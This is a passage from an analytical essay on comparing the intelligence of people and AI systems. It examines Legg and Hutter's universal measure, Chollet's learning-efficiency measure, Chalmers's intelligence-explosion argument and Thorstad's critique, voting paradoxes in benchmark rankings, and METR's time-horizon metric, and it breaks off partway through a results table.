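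Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank on their measure, though it is meant to cover every agent. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses, and they wonder whether a person might score no better than some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the measure, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition may be sound even if tests only approximate it, and mathematicians define randomness in a similarly uncomputable way. An earlier test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests how an approximation might look. Test-takers supply the next letter in sequences of measured complexity, from "a, d, g, j" (complexity 9, answer m) to "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (complexity 12, answer g). Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with people,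 but they think completing sequences is too passive to be the whole of intelligence.

### How a change of computer can reverse the ranking

Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere except in two environments, where agent A scores 1 and 0 and agent B scores 0.2 and 1. If the environments' complexities are 2 and 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so A gets 0.25 from this pair and B gets 0.05 + 0.031, or about 0.081. A is then more intelligent by a wide margin. If the complexities are 5 and 2 instead, A gets 0.031 and B gets 0.006 + 0.25, or about 0.256. B now leads by even more, although both agents perform as before in each environment. A leads only if the second environment is at least one bit more complex than the first.

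Which of two tasks is more complex can depend on the programming language, because K is the length of the shortest program for a task. A task that takes one line in a language with a suitable built-in command may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a reference machine, an idealised computer on which all the programs run. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a translation program. Switching to a different universal machine therefore lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of a translator, which is a fixed number of bits.

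A fixed number of bits hardly matters for very long strings, so mathematicians usually treat K as almost independent of the machine. In the formula for intelligence, however, K is an exponent, so three extra bits divide an environment's weight by 8, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. Most of the weight lies on environments with short programs, where a few bits make the most difference. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but shortly afterwards they list "objective" among the measure's properties.

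Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights, and they describe their results as "entirely negative". They use a slightly wider class of environments and count later rewards for less, but the measure is otherwise the same. In one environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. They give this environment 0.999 of the total weight and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others. These weights are legitimate because every environment still has some. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it could do in the other environments. They can therefore bring the score of AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, as close to zero as they like by making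 hell the result of the action it would take first and giving that environment enough of the weight.

The trick also works in the other direction. For any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some choice of weights brings its score as close as desired to the maximum. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

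An AIXI that takes such weights as its starting beliefs follows the favoured policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, its experience is the same as it would be in a normal world, so it never gets evidence against the threat of hell. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the favoured policy gets every third digit right. The AIXI will keep getting a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get about half.

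Researchers can partly fix AIXI's trouble with bad starting beliefs by making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends doing this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a time as if one possible environment, picked at random, were the true one. But exploration changes only the agent, and any agent's score still depends on the reference machine used to measure it.

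Without weights, one agent could be ranked above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for the second's. Another computable environment reverses the rewards. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere, so any ranking of the two depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

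They built their machines to cause problems for the definition and call them unnatural, and they don't claim that every change of machine reverses the ranking. But they show that the definition by itself doesn't exclude such machines, so a defender has to find another reason to exclude them.

### Why equal weights don't help

If every possible problem counts equally, all methods of searching for good solutions do equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1997.

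For example, suppose there are three boxes, and each either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time, never the same one twice, until a coin turns up. One searcher goes from left to right, another goes from right to left, and a third chooses each box by an elaborate theory. If all eight arrangements count equally, each searcher finds a coin in the first box they open in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one, and finds nothing in the arrangement where all the boxes are empty. The theory doesn't help, because finding the first box empty gives no information about the other two. If coins lie on the left more often than on the right, the searcher who starts on the left does better, but only because the arrangements no longer count equally.

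Some critics have concluded from the no free lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their definition, because they don't weight environments equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that, with weights that favour simplicity, some search methods beat others if there are enough places to search. The number needed depends on the reference machine, and the advantage may be small. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise notes that such theorems need very strong assumptions that problems lack structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

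So the theorem leaves rankings possible, but every ranking presupposes a view of which problems matter. Even equal weights presuppose the strange view that a world with no patterns deserves as much attention as one with regularities an agent can learn. Favouring simple environments is far more sensible for agents in our universe, where learning from experience plainly works. But this reason depends on what our universe is like, and it supports simplicity in general without selecting a particular machine to measure it. Some readers reject even the general principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that any weighting assumes environments can be compared and added up, which pluralists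 deny.

### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejects the attempt to cover every environment. He infers from the no-free-lunch theorem that any learner has to make assumptions about its problems, and he thinks human assumptions suit a fairly narrow range of problems. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, have more difficulty in three, and cannot do it in four. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably swims and jumps well too, so we can call people more or less fit, but even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. He therefore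 considers "universal intelligence" an unsound goal and wants a measure tied to a stated scope of tasks.

He also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge or giving it more practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. We can reasonably take that level of skill in a person as a sign of a general ability to learn, because the person must have acquired it in part of one lifetime, but we can't infer the same about a program that had 45,000 years of practice.

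Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knows before training), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For each task, the core of his formula is:

value of the task × skill threshold × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He averages this over the possible courses of training, counting only those in which the system reaches the threshold, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets half the credit. He then averages over all the tasks in the scope. Priors are the fraction of the shortest adequate solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant and new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that the system could not get from its starting state and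 the best solution to the practice problems. If solving the practice problems is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

Three hypothetical learners always reach the same threshold on a single task. The task's value multiplied by the threshold is 1.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
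| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

An examiner who saw only the final results would rate the quick learner, the slow learner and the pre-programmed system as equal. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner scores twice as high as the slow one. Built-in knowledge lowers the pre-programmed system's score both by increasing the denominator and by leaving the system less to generalise.

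Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds in enough environments. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can come very near the top score on this measure by memorising AIXI's moves for the first part of its lifetime. Chollet, however, regards a table of answers as the product of somebody else's intelligence. The two definitions can therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders, even if everyone agrees on the tasks and their weights.

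### Chollet's conditions for comparing people and machines

Chollet derives three conditions for a fair comparison. The systems must share a scope, meaning they can all learn to do the tasks being compared. The comparison must use a fixed threshold of skill that all of them can reach, since it means little to compare the efficiency of a learner who stops at a beginner's level with that of one who becomes an expert. It must also account for priors. The formula does this in principle, but Chollet admits that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly. Under these conditions, the more intelligent system needs less experience, on average, to reach the threshold.

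The biology exam, in which a person scored 70 and a language model 85, fails at least two of the conditions. It gives two final scores but sets no common threshold, and nobody has tried to put the model's reading and the person's years of experience on one scale. In Chollet's terms, the exam compares skill but not intelligence. An examiner could make the comparison fair by inventing a branch of biology new to both, setting a pass mark, and counting how many lessons each needed to reach it.

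This is roughly the idea behind Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the forerunner of the ARC-AGI tests. Each task gives about three examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The test-taker must work out the rule and build the answer for a new grid. The tasks avoid words and learned symbols. Chollet wanted them to require only what developmental psychologists think people are born with: some grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

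Chollet's conditions also exclude from the comparison any task on which a machine can't reach the human threshold or a person can't reach the machine's, even though that task may be the one employers or governments care about most. A system that outperformed every expert after training on a vast amount of data could still have a low score. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure for someone who just wants the task done. His definition may therefore work very well for questions about learning but be of little use to someone who wants to know what a machine can do.

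### Whether the result is still universal

Defenders of Legg and Hutter can try to restrict the reference machines, and Legg and Hutter themselves suggest allowing only simple ones. They expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and say the order of their sample agents is not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. But this is hard to check on real agents. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it isn't straightforward to build a practical test from a measure that a computer can only approach in the limit.

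Measuring how simple a machine is requires another reference machine. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by comparing all the machines according to how short a program each needs to imitate the others. He hoped the comparison would yield a stable preferred machine, but none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a machine that everyone trusts. Leike and Hutter point out that this just moves the choice to the trusted machine.

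Requiring a short translator may not exclude rigged machines. Leike and Hutter calculate an upper limit on the length of the translator that a normal machine needs to imitate one rigged in favour of some policy. This limit depends partly on the length of the policy's program. The program for "do nothing" is tiny and adds almost nothing to the translator, so a machine rigged for idleness might still meet the requirement.

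A more modest defence would accept only rankings that are the same on every machine in a stated class. In the example with two environments, A outranks B on every machine that makes the first environment at least one bit simpler than the second, so the ranking holds throughout any class containing only such machines. Some pairs of agents would have no ranking, because their order differs from machine to machine. It is unknown whether a person and a particular language model would be one of those pairs, and it is hard to see how anyone would settle this exactly, since nobody can compute K.

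The other defence is to state the definition's scope, as Chollet does. He calls the value of each task subjective, and says that anyone measuring human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience. These values also put skill at chess and skill at cookery into a common unit. His formula still assumes a fixed reference machine, because he too measures information by the length of programs. He divides by the length of the solution, so a difference of a few bits matters less when solutions are long, but the result still depends on the choice of machine.

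Both definitions are universal in a limited sense, because the same procedure applies to a person, a dog or a program. Neither produces a ranking until somebody supplies weights. Chollet's weights are relative to human concerns from the start. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on a reference machine, which need not reflect anything human. But people have to choose that machine from infinitely many, and the most persuasive argument for calling one "natural" is likely to be that it can describe the environments we already find ordinary with short programs.

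This is closer to Barack and Jaegle's view than Legg and Hutter intended, since performance alone doesn't produce an overall ranking. But once someone has fixed the weights, it is no longer a matter of opinion which of two agents scores higher. If the weights will reflect human concerns anyway, a researcher could also list tasks that matter to people and count how many each new system can do, without defining intelligence.

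## The proposal to track gains in capability instead of intelligence

A researcher can track gains in capability without deciding whether people and machines share a property called intelligence. She picks some abilities that matter for her purpose and checks whether this year's system has more of them than last year's. Chalmers sets out the case for an intelligence explosion twice, once with the word "intelligence" and once without it, which shows that the case can be stated in terms of abilities alone.

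### The intelligence explosion without intelligence

In the first version, Chalmers assumes a single measure of intelligence and builds on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines more intelligent than people would design even better machines. He adds a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor that is more intelligent by the same proportion, the systems soon become far more intelligent than people.

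For readers who doubt that intelligence has a single measure, Chalmers restates the argument in terms of cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities that we can compare between systems. He needs a capacity G that helps a system create other systems with more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a particular kind of reasoning. Good programmers could write programs that program even better, and if reasoning improves along with programming, it will grow rapidly too.

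To make this exact, he lets G give every system a positive number, with the higher number going to whichever of two systems has more of the capacity. He writes G′ for the highest value of G that a system could give to something it creates. The argument then has two premises:

- G is self-amplifying, starting from us. We can create a system with more G than we have. In the line of ever-better systems that follows, whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.
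- G "loosely tracks" H along that line. Whatever level of H we name, there is a level of G high enough to guarantee it.

Chalmers concludes that G and H will both rise far above human levels, unless a "defeater" such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop keeps the systems from using their capacities.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times its makers' G, so by the first premise it can build a system with a G of at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next system reaches at least 133, and after 49 generations G has grown more than a hundredfold. The premises only have to hold for one type of system that people can build, and the growth only has to last for enough generations, not forever.

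Most of the capacities that people hope for or worry about, such as doing science, making weapons, keeping the peace or being happy, don't amplify themselves. Such a capacity, H, will explode only if it rises with a self-amplifying capacity, G. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations a substantive open question, though he makes the premise easier to satisfy by letting G track the capacity to create systems with H. For example, a brilliant designer needn't be happy but might be good at designing happy systems.

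This version requires less of a common measure than the original did, because it compares systems on one ability at a time and so needs no overall ranking of minds and no weights for unlike abilities. But people are the first entry in the series, so they still have to be on the same scale of G as the machines. That scale also needs a true zero, because the first premise compares ratios. Yet Chalmers's definition of "measures" requires only that G put systems in the right order, though he adds in brackets that one might also want degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity.

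### Objections to the new version

Chalmers's argument covers any capacity G that meets its premises, and he offers programming as a candidate. That generality seems acceptable, but nobody can test a claim about an unspecified quantity. The argument therefore supports no conclusion about the actual world until someone names a capacity, finds a way to measure it and gives evidence that it amplifies itself.

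At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that the same reasoning might apply to teaching. If we could train a "superteacher", better than every existing teacher at all teaching activities, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers tells the story in his reply to 26 commentaries on the original paper. He doubts that we know how to train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would soon bring diminishing returns. A defender of the reasoning can say that designing AI is different, but has to show this with facts about design.

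Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He suggests that Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, had only slightly more design ability than an average person, and that this small difference let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

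The example still fails if it is restated in terms of design ability instead of intelligence. Thorstad points out that Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all, in which case nothing was amplified. He also sees no reason to call Turing's lead over the average person small. That last point is hard to settle because nobody has a unit for measuring design ability.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure of capability humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He adds that the argument may work just as well with a less human-centred measure.

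Tracking gains in capability is a good approach for someone interested in consequences. An employer who wants the accounts done needs to know how well a machine does them by the employer's own standards. But a low score then shows only that the system lacks something humans value, as an ant would on an accountancy test, and not that the system is unintelligent.

Other critics thought AI would leave something out. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replies that anyone who equates intelligence with understanding can restate the whole argument in terms of understanding. He adds that engineers could give an AI a body and a culture by putting it in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or could simulate its physical and cultural environment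 with somewhat more computing power.

That answers the claim that machines must always lack a body and a culture. But it also partly supports Barack and Jaegle's view that abilities belong to an agent together with its setting. If an AI does better after its designers give it a robot body and a society to live in, the gain comes at least partly from the body and the society. Measuring how much the AI itself had improved would require testing the old version with the same body and society.

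### What a gain shows before anyone chooses weights

Suppose a system scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 on three tests, and its successor, tested under the same conditions, scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The successor dominates the earlier system because it is better on two tests and no worse on the third. If the tests have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the weighted total rises by 0.3w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is positive for any positive weights. People who disagree about how much each test matters must still agree that the successor did better overall on these three tests.

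They may disagree about how it compares with a person who scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, because the person scores lower on the first test and higher on the other two.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with 90% on test 1 and 5% on each other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later system | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.575 |
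| Person | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.733 | 0.535 |

The later system can overtake the person only if the first test carries more than 80% of the weight. Few people would weight the tests this way for a general ranking, but someone who needs only the first ability would give the other two no weight.

The person did dominate the earlier system, though, and doesn't dominate the later one, so some progress towards human performance can be described without weights. A machine may start worse than a person at everything on the list, then become better at some things and worse at others, and finally become at least as good at all of them. But the middle stage can last a very long time. It would include both a system that scored 1, 1 and 0.2 and one that scored 0.51, 0 and 0.

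Measuring progress is therefore easier than comparing different kinds of mind, mainly because a system tends to resemble its predecessor more than it resembles a person. But a successor won't always dominate its predecessor. If the successor had scored 0.19 on the third test instead of 0.2, it would not have dominated, and somebody would have had to decide whether the small loss mattered. Dominance is more impressive on a longer list of tests, but also much less likely. If two systems were equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tests, the chance that one of them would win all ten is 1 in 512.

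Human capabilities can also change. The economist Robin Hanson reminded Chalmers of the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, which would add up to 90 points in 300 years if it continued. Chalmers defines "human level" as the level of humans now, and he counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. Comparisons over long periods require some rule of this kind, but a different rule could put the same machine above or below the human level.

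When neither side does at least as well as the other on every test, which one scores higher overall depends on how the tests are weighted. Barack and Jaegle give the simplest case, with two tests and two agents. A specialist scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, while an all-rounder scores 0.5 on both. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the specialist's total is w and the all-rounder's is always 0.5. The specialist is therefore ahead if w is more than 0.5, behind if it is less, and level if it is exactly 0.5.

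Barack and Jaegle think that a believer in universal intelligence who weights the tests equally must call these agents equally intelligent. They find this hard to accept as a fact about the agents. The tie is acceptable as a result of the weights, as long as whoever reports it also states that half a mark on one test counted as much as half a mark on the other.

### Letting the tasks vote

One could try to avoid weights by discarding the scores, ranking the systems on each task, and combining the rankings with a neutral rule, much as an election combines ballots. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) study benchmarks (standard sets of tests) by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark "ordinal" if it combines rankings and "cardinal" if it averages scores.

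For ordinal benchmarks, they prove a version of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published about voting in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the final order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final order.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are in the table.
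- The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of results.

Many ordinal benchmarks break the condition about other models, because they rank each model by how often it beats the rest. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then add a fourth, D.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
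| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B each win 10 of their comparisons with other models and C wins 7, so A and B tie for first place. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, an error that doesn't change the order.) D is worse than B on all nine tasks, and A and B perform just as they did before. If A were a person and the others were machines, adding an inferior machine to the comparison would put the person behind the best machine instead of level with it.

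D would not affect a majority vote between each pair, but such a vote produces no winner on these nine tasks. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each of the three loses to one of the others.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt show that averages can be unstable too. They make tasks noisier by replacing some correct answers in the answer key with random ones, which leaves the expected order of the models unchanged. Suppose model X scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two tests of yes-or-no questions, while Y scores 0.7 and 0.75. X has the higher average, by 0.75 to 0.725. If half of the first test's answer key becomes random, X's expected score on that test falls to 0.7 and Y's to 0.6. X still wins the first test and loses the second, but Y now has the higher average, by 0.675 to 0.65. The noise shrank the gap on the first test, and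 even an unweighted average gives more influence to tests with larger gaps, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the rankings on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They also measured diversity, or how much the order of the models varied between tasks within each benchmark. The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. A benchmark made of copies of one task is perfectly stable but has no diversity. None of the benchmarks combined diversity and stability better than a linear trade-off between copies of one task and random rankings. Unlike the theorem, this result is an experimental finding about existing benchmarks, so a future benchmark might avoid the trade-off.

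Comparing people and machines is still awkward because a fair comparison presumably needs a wide variety of tasks, and that variety makes a combined ranking fragile.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more hopeful. They think it is unreasonable to require a rule for benchmarks to handle every possible combination of results, because real results follow patterns. In one helpful pattern, all the models can be placed on a single line, say from small and quick to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority votes on such "single-peaked" results never form a cycle.

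Gordienko and colleagues checked this on a set of exams in 57 subjects, with measures such as accuracy, time taken and length of answer as the voters. In formal logic, the older model GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers searched through combinations of models and measures and found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they averaged ranks, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

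But single-peaked results were also common, appearing in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (about 41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. So a benchmark's designers can check for this pattern before they publish a ranking, and where they find it, a majority vote will be consistent. They can't assume the pattern will hold once people are ranked too, since Gordienko and colleagues ranked only machines. Even a consistent vote counts every measure equally, which is itself a choice of weights.

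None of this affects a system that beats its predecessor on every task. Arrow's second condition requires the final order to rank that system above its predecessor, and any sensible rule for combining the results does so.

### How large a gain is

Dominance shows that a system has improved, but not by how much. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that machines have closed half the gap with people, require a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

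Suppose three successive models make one mistake in 10 tasks, one in 100 and one in 1,000. Their reliability grows tenfold each time if it is measured in tasks per mistake, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If it is measured as a success rate, it goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, so the second gain is a tenth of the first and no later model can pass 100%. Both scales put the models in the same order. If reliability were Chalmers's G, his premise about ratios would hold on the first scale but not on the second.

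Chalmers accepts that if the explosion argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. That may exclude some bizarre scales, but most people have no intuition about whether 99.9% accuracy is a small or a huge improvement on 99%. It depends on how serious a mistake would be, so the difference matters far more to an airline than to somebody sorting holiday photographs.

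The word "growth" is ambiguous too. Thorstad points out that a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, but equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore grows at a steady relative rate but an accelerating absolute rate. It takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold, while a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350. These calculations are easy for quantities like money or population, but for intelligence they assume the kind of scale that is in dispute.

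Thorstad notes that the best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad doesn't believe this and doesn't expect his readers to. He says that anyone who accepts such a figure must explain what "intelligence" means in it. They must also explain why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems, or the almost godlike powers that people attribute to future machines.

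The definitions in the previous section don't make the figure easier to accept. No agent can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's measure, so a 33-million-fold rise would have to start from a score of about 0.00000003 or less. Thorstad mentions Chollet's learning efficiency as another possible measure, but a system running on a chip with more transistors doesn't necessarily learn from fewer examples.

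Much of what extra transistors provide is speed, and Chalmers explicitly assumes that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. But he finds this distinction hard to maintain. In his reply to the commentators, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be many levels beyond us even if its reasoning were no better than theirs. Capability is simpler in this respect because a time limit can be one of the stated conditions. A faster system can do more in an hour, whether or not it counts as more intelligent.

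Thorstad also argues that performance has grown much more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

This is good evidence of diminishing returns on the scales in the survey, but the straight line partly reflects the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each decade. Thorstad could fairly answer that people who predict an explosion should be the ones to choose and defend a scale.

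Exponential growth on a well-chosen scale still wouldn't show that the growth will last. Thorstad gives the example of the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Research often slows in a similar way as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on without end, the total improvement would be only about 21%.

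Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance with a consistent pattern of exponential increase. The research organisation METR has since proposed one based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. Another research organisation, Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. Both measures can show that newer models are ahead of older ones, but they can show how far ahead only if their units can be justified.

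## Two measures of capability gains: task length in human time and pooled benchmark scores

On METR's measure, a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary benchmarks go out of date quickly. Models from five years ago score near zero on tests hard enough for today's models, and tests that suited the older models no longer separate the new ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

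### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the test-taker picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer can mark every task.

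METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They define a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 20 and 80 minutes, the task's length is √(20 × 80) = 40 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 50. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates.

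The model then attempts each task about eight times through a harness, which is software that gives it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Some tasks are scored on a scale instead of as a pass or fail. For these, the researchers count a result as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of the task's length. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 and log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, while a chance of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

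log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.
- β (beta) is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

A statistical program finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6.

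| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds must be 1.39. Each halving of task length adds 0.6, so the task must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter than an hour, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. That is about a fifth of the one-hour 50% horizon, a typical gap, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

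The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 18 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because METR has too few tasks to measure near-perfect reliability, and a different curve through the same 50% point gives a different answer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the possibility that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds and an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

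A horizon measures task length by how long the work takes people. One of the original paper's main authors complained in a January 2026 note that it is misread as the length of time a model can work by itself (METR 2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, reports that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR would also treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

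A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can also succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore describes performance across a collection of tasks, and an employer can't use it to determine the model's chance of success on one particular two-hour job.

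### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since then. In January 2026, METR (2026) released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Earlier estimate | January 2026 estimate | Confidence interval for the new estimate |
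|---|---|---|---|
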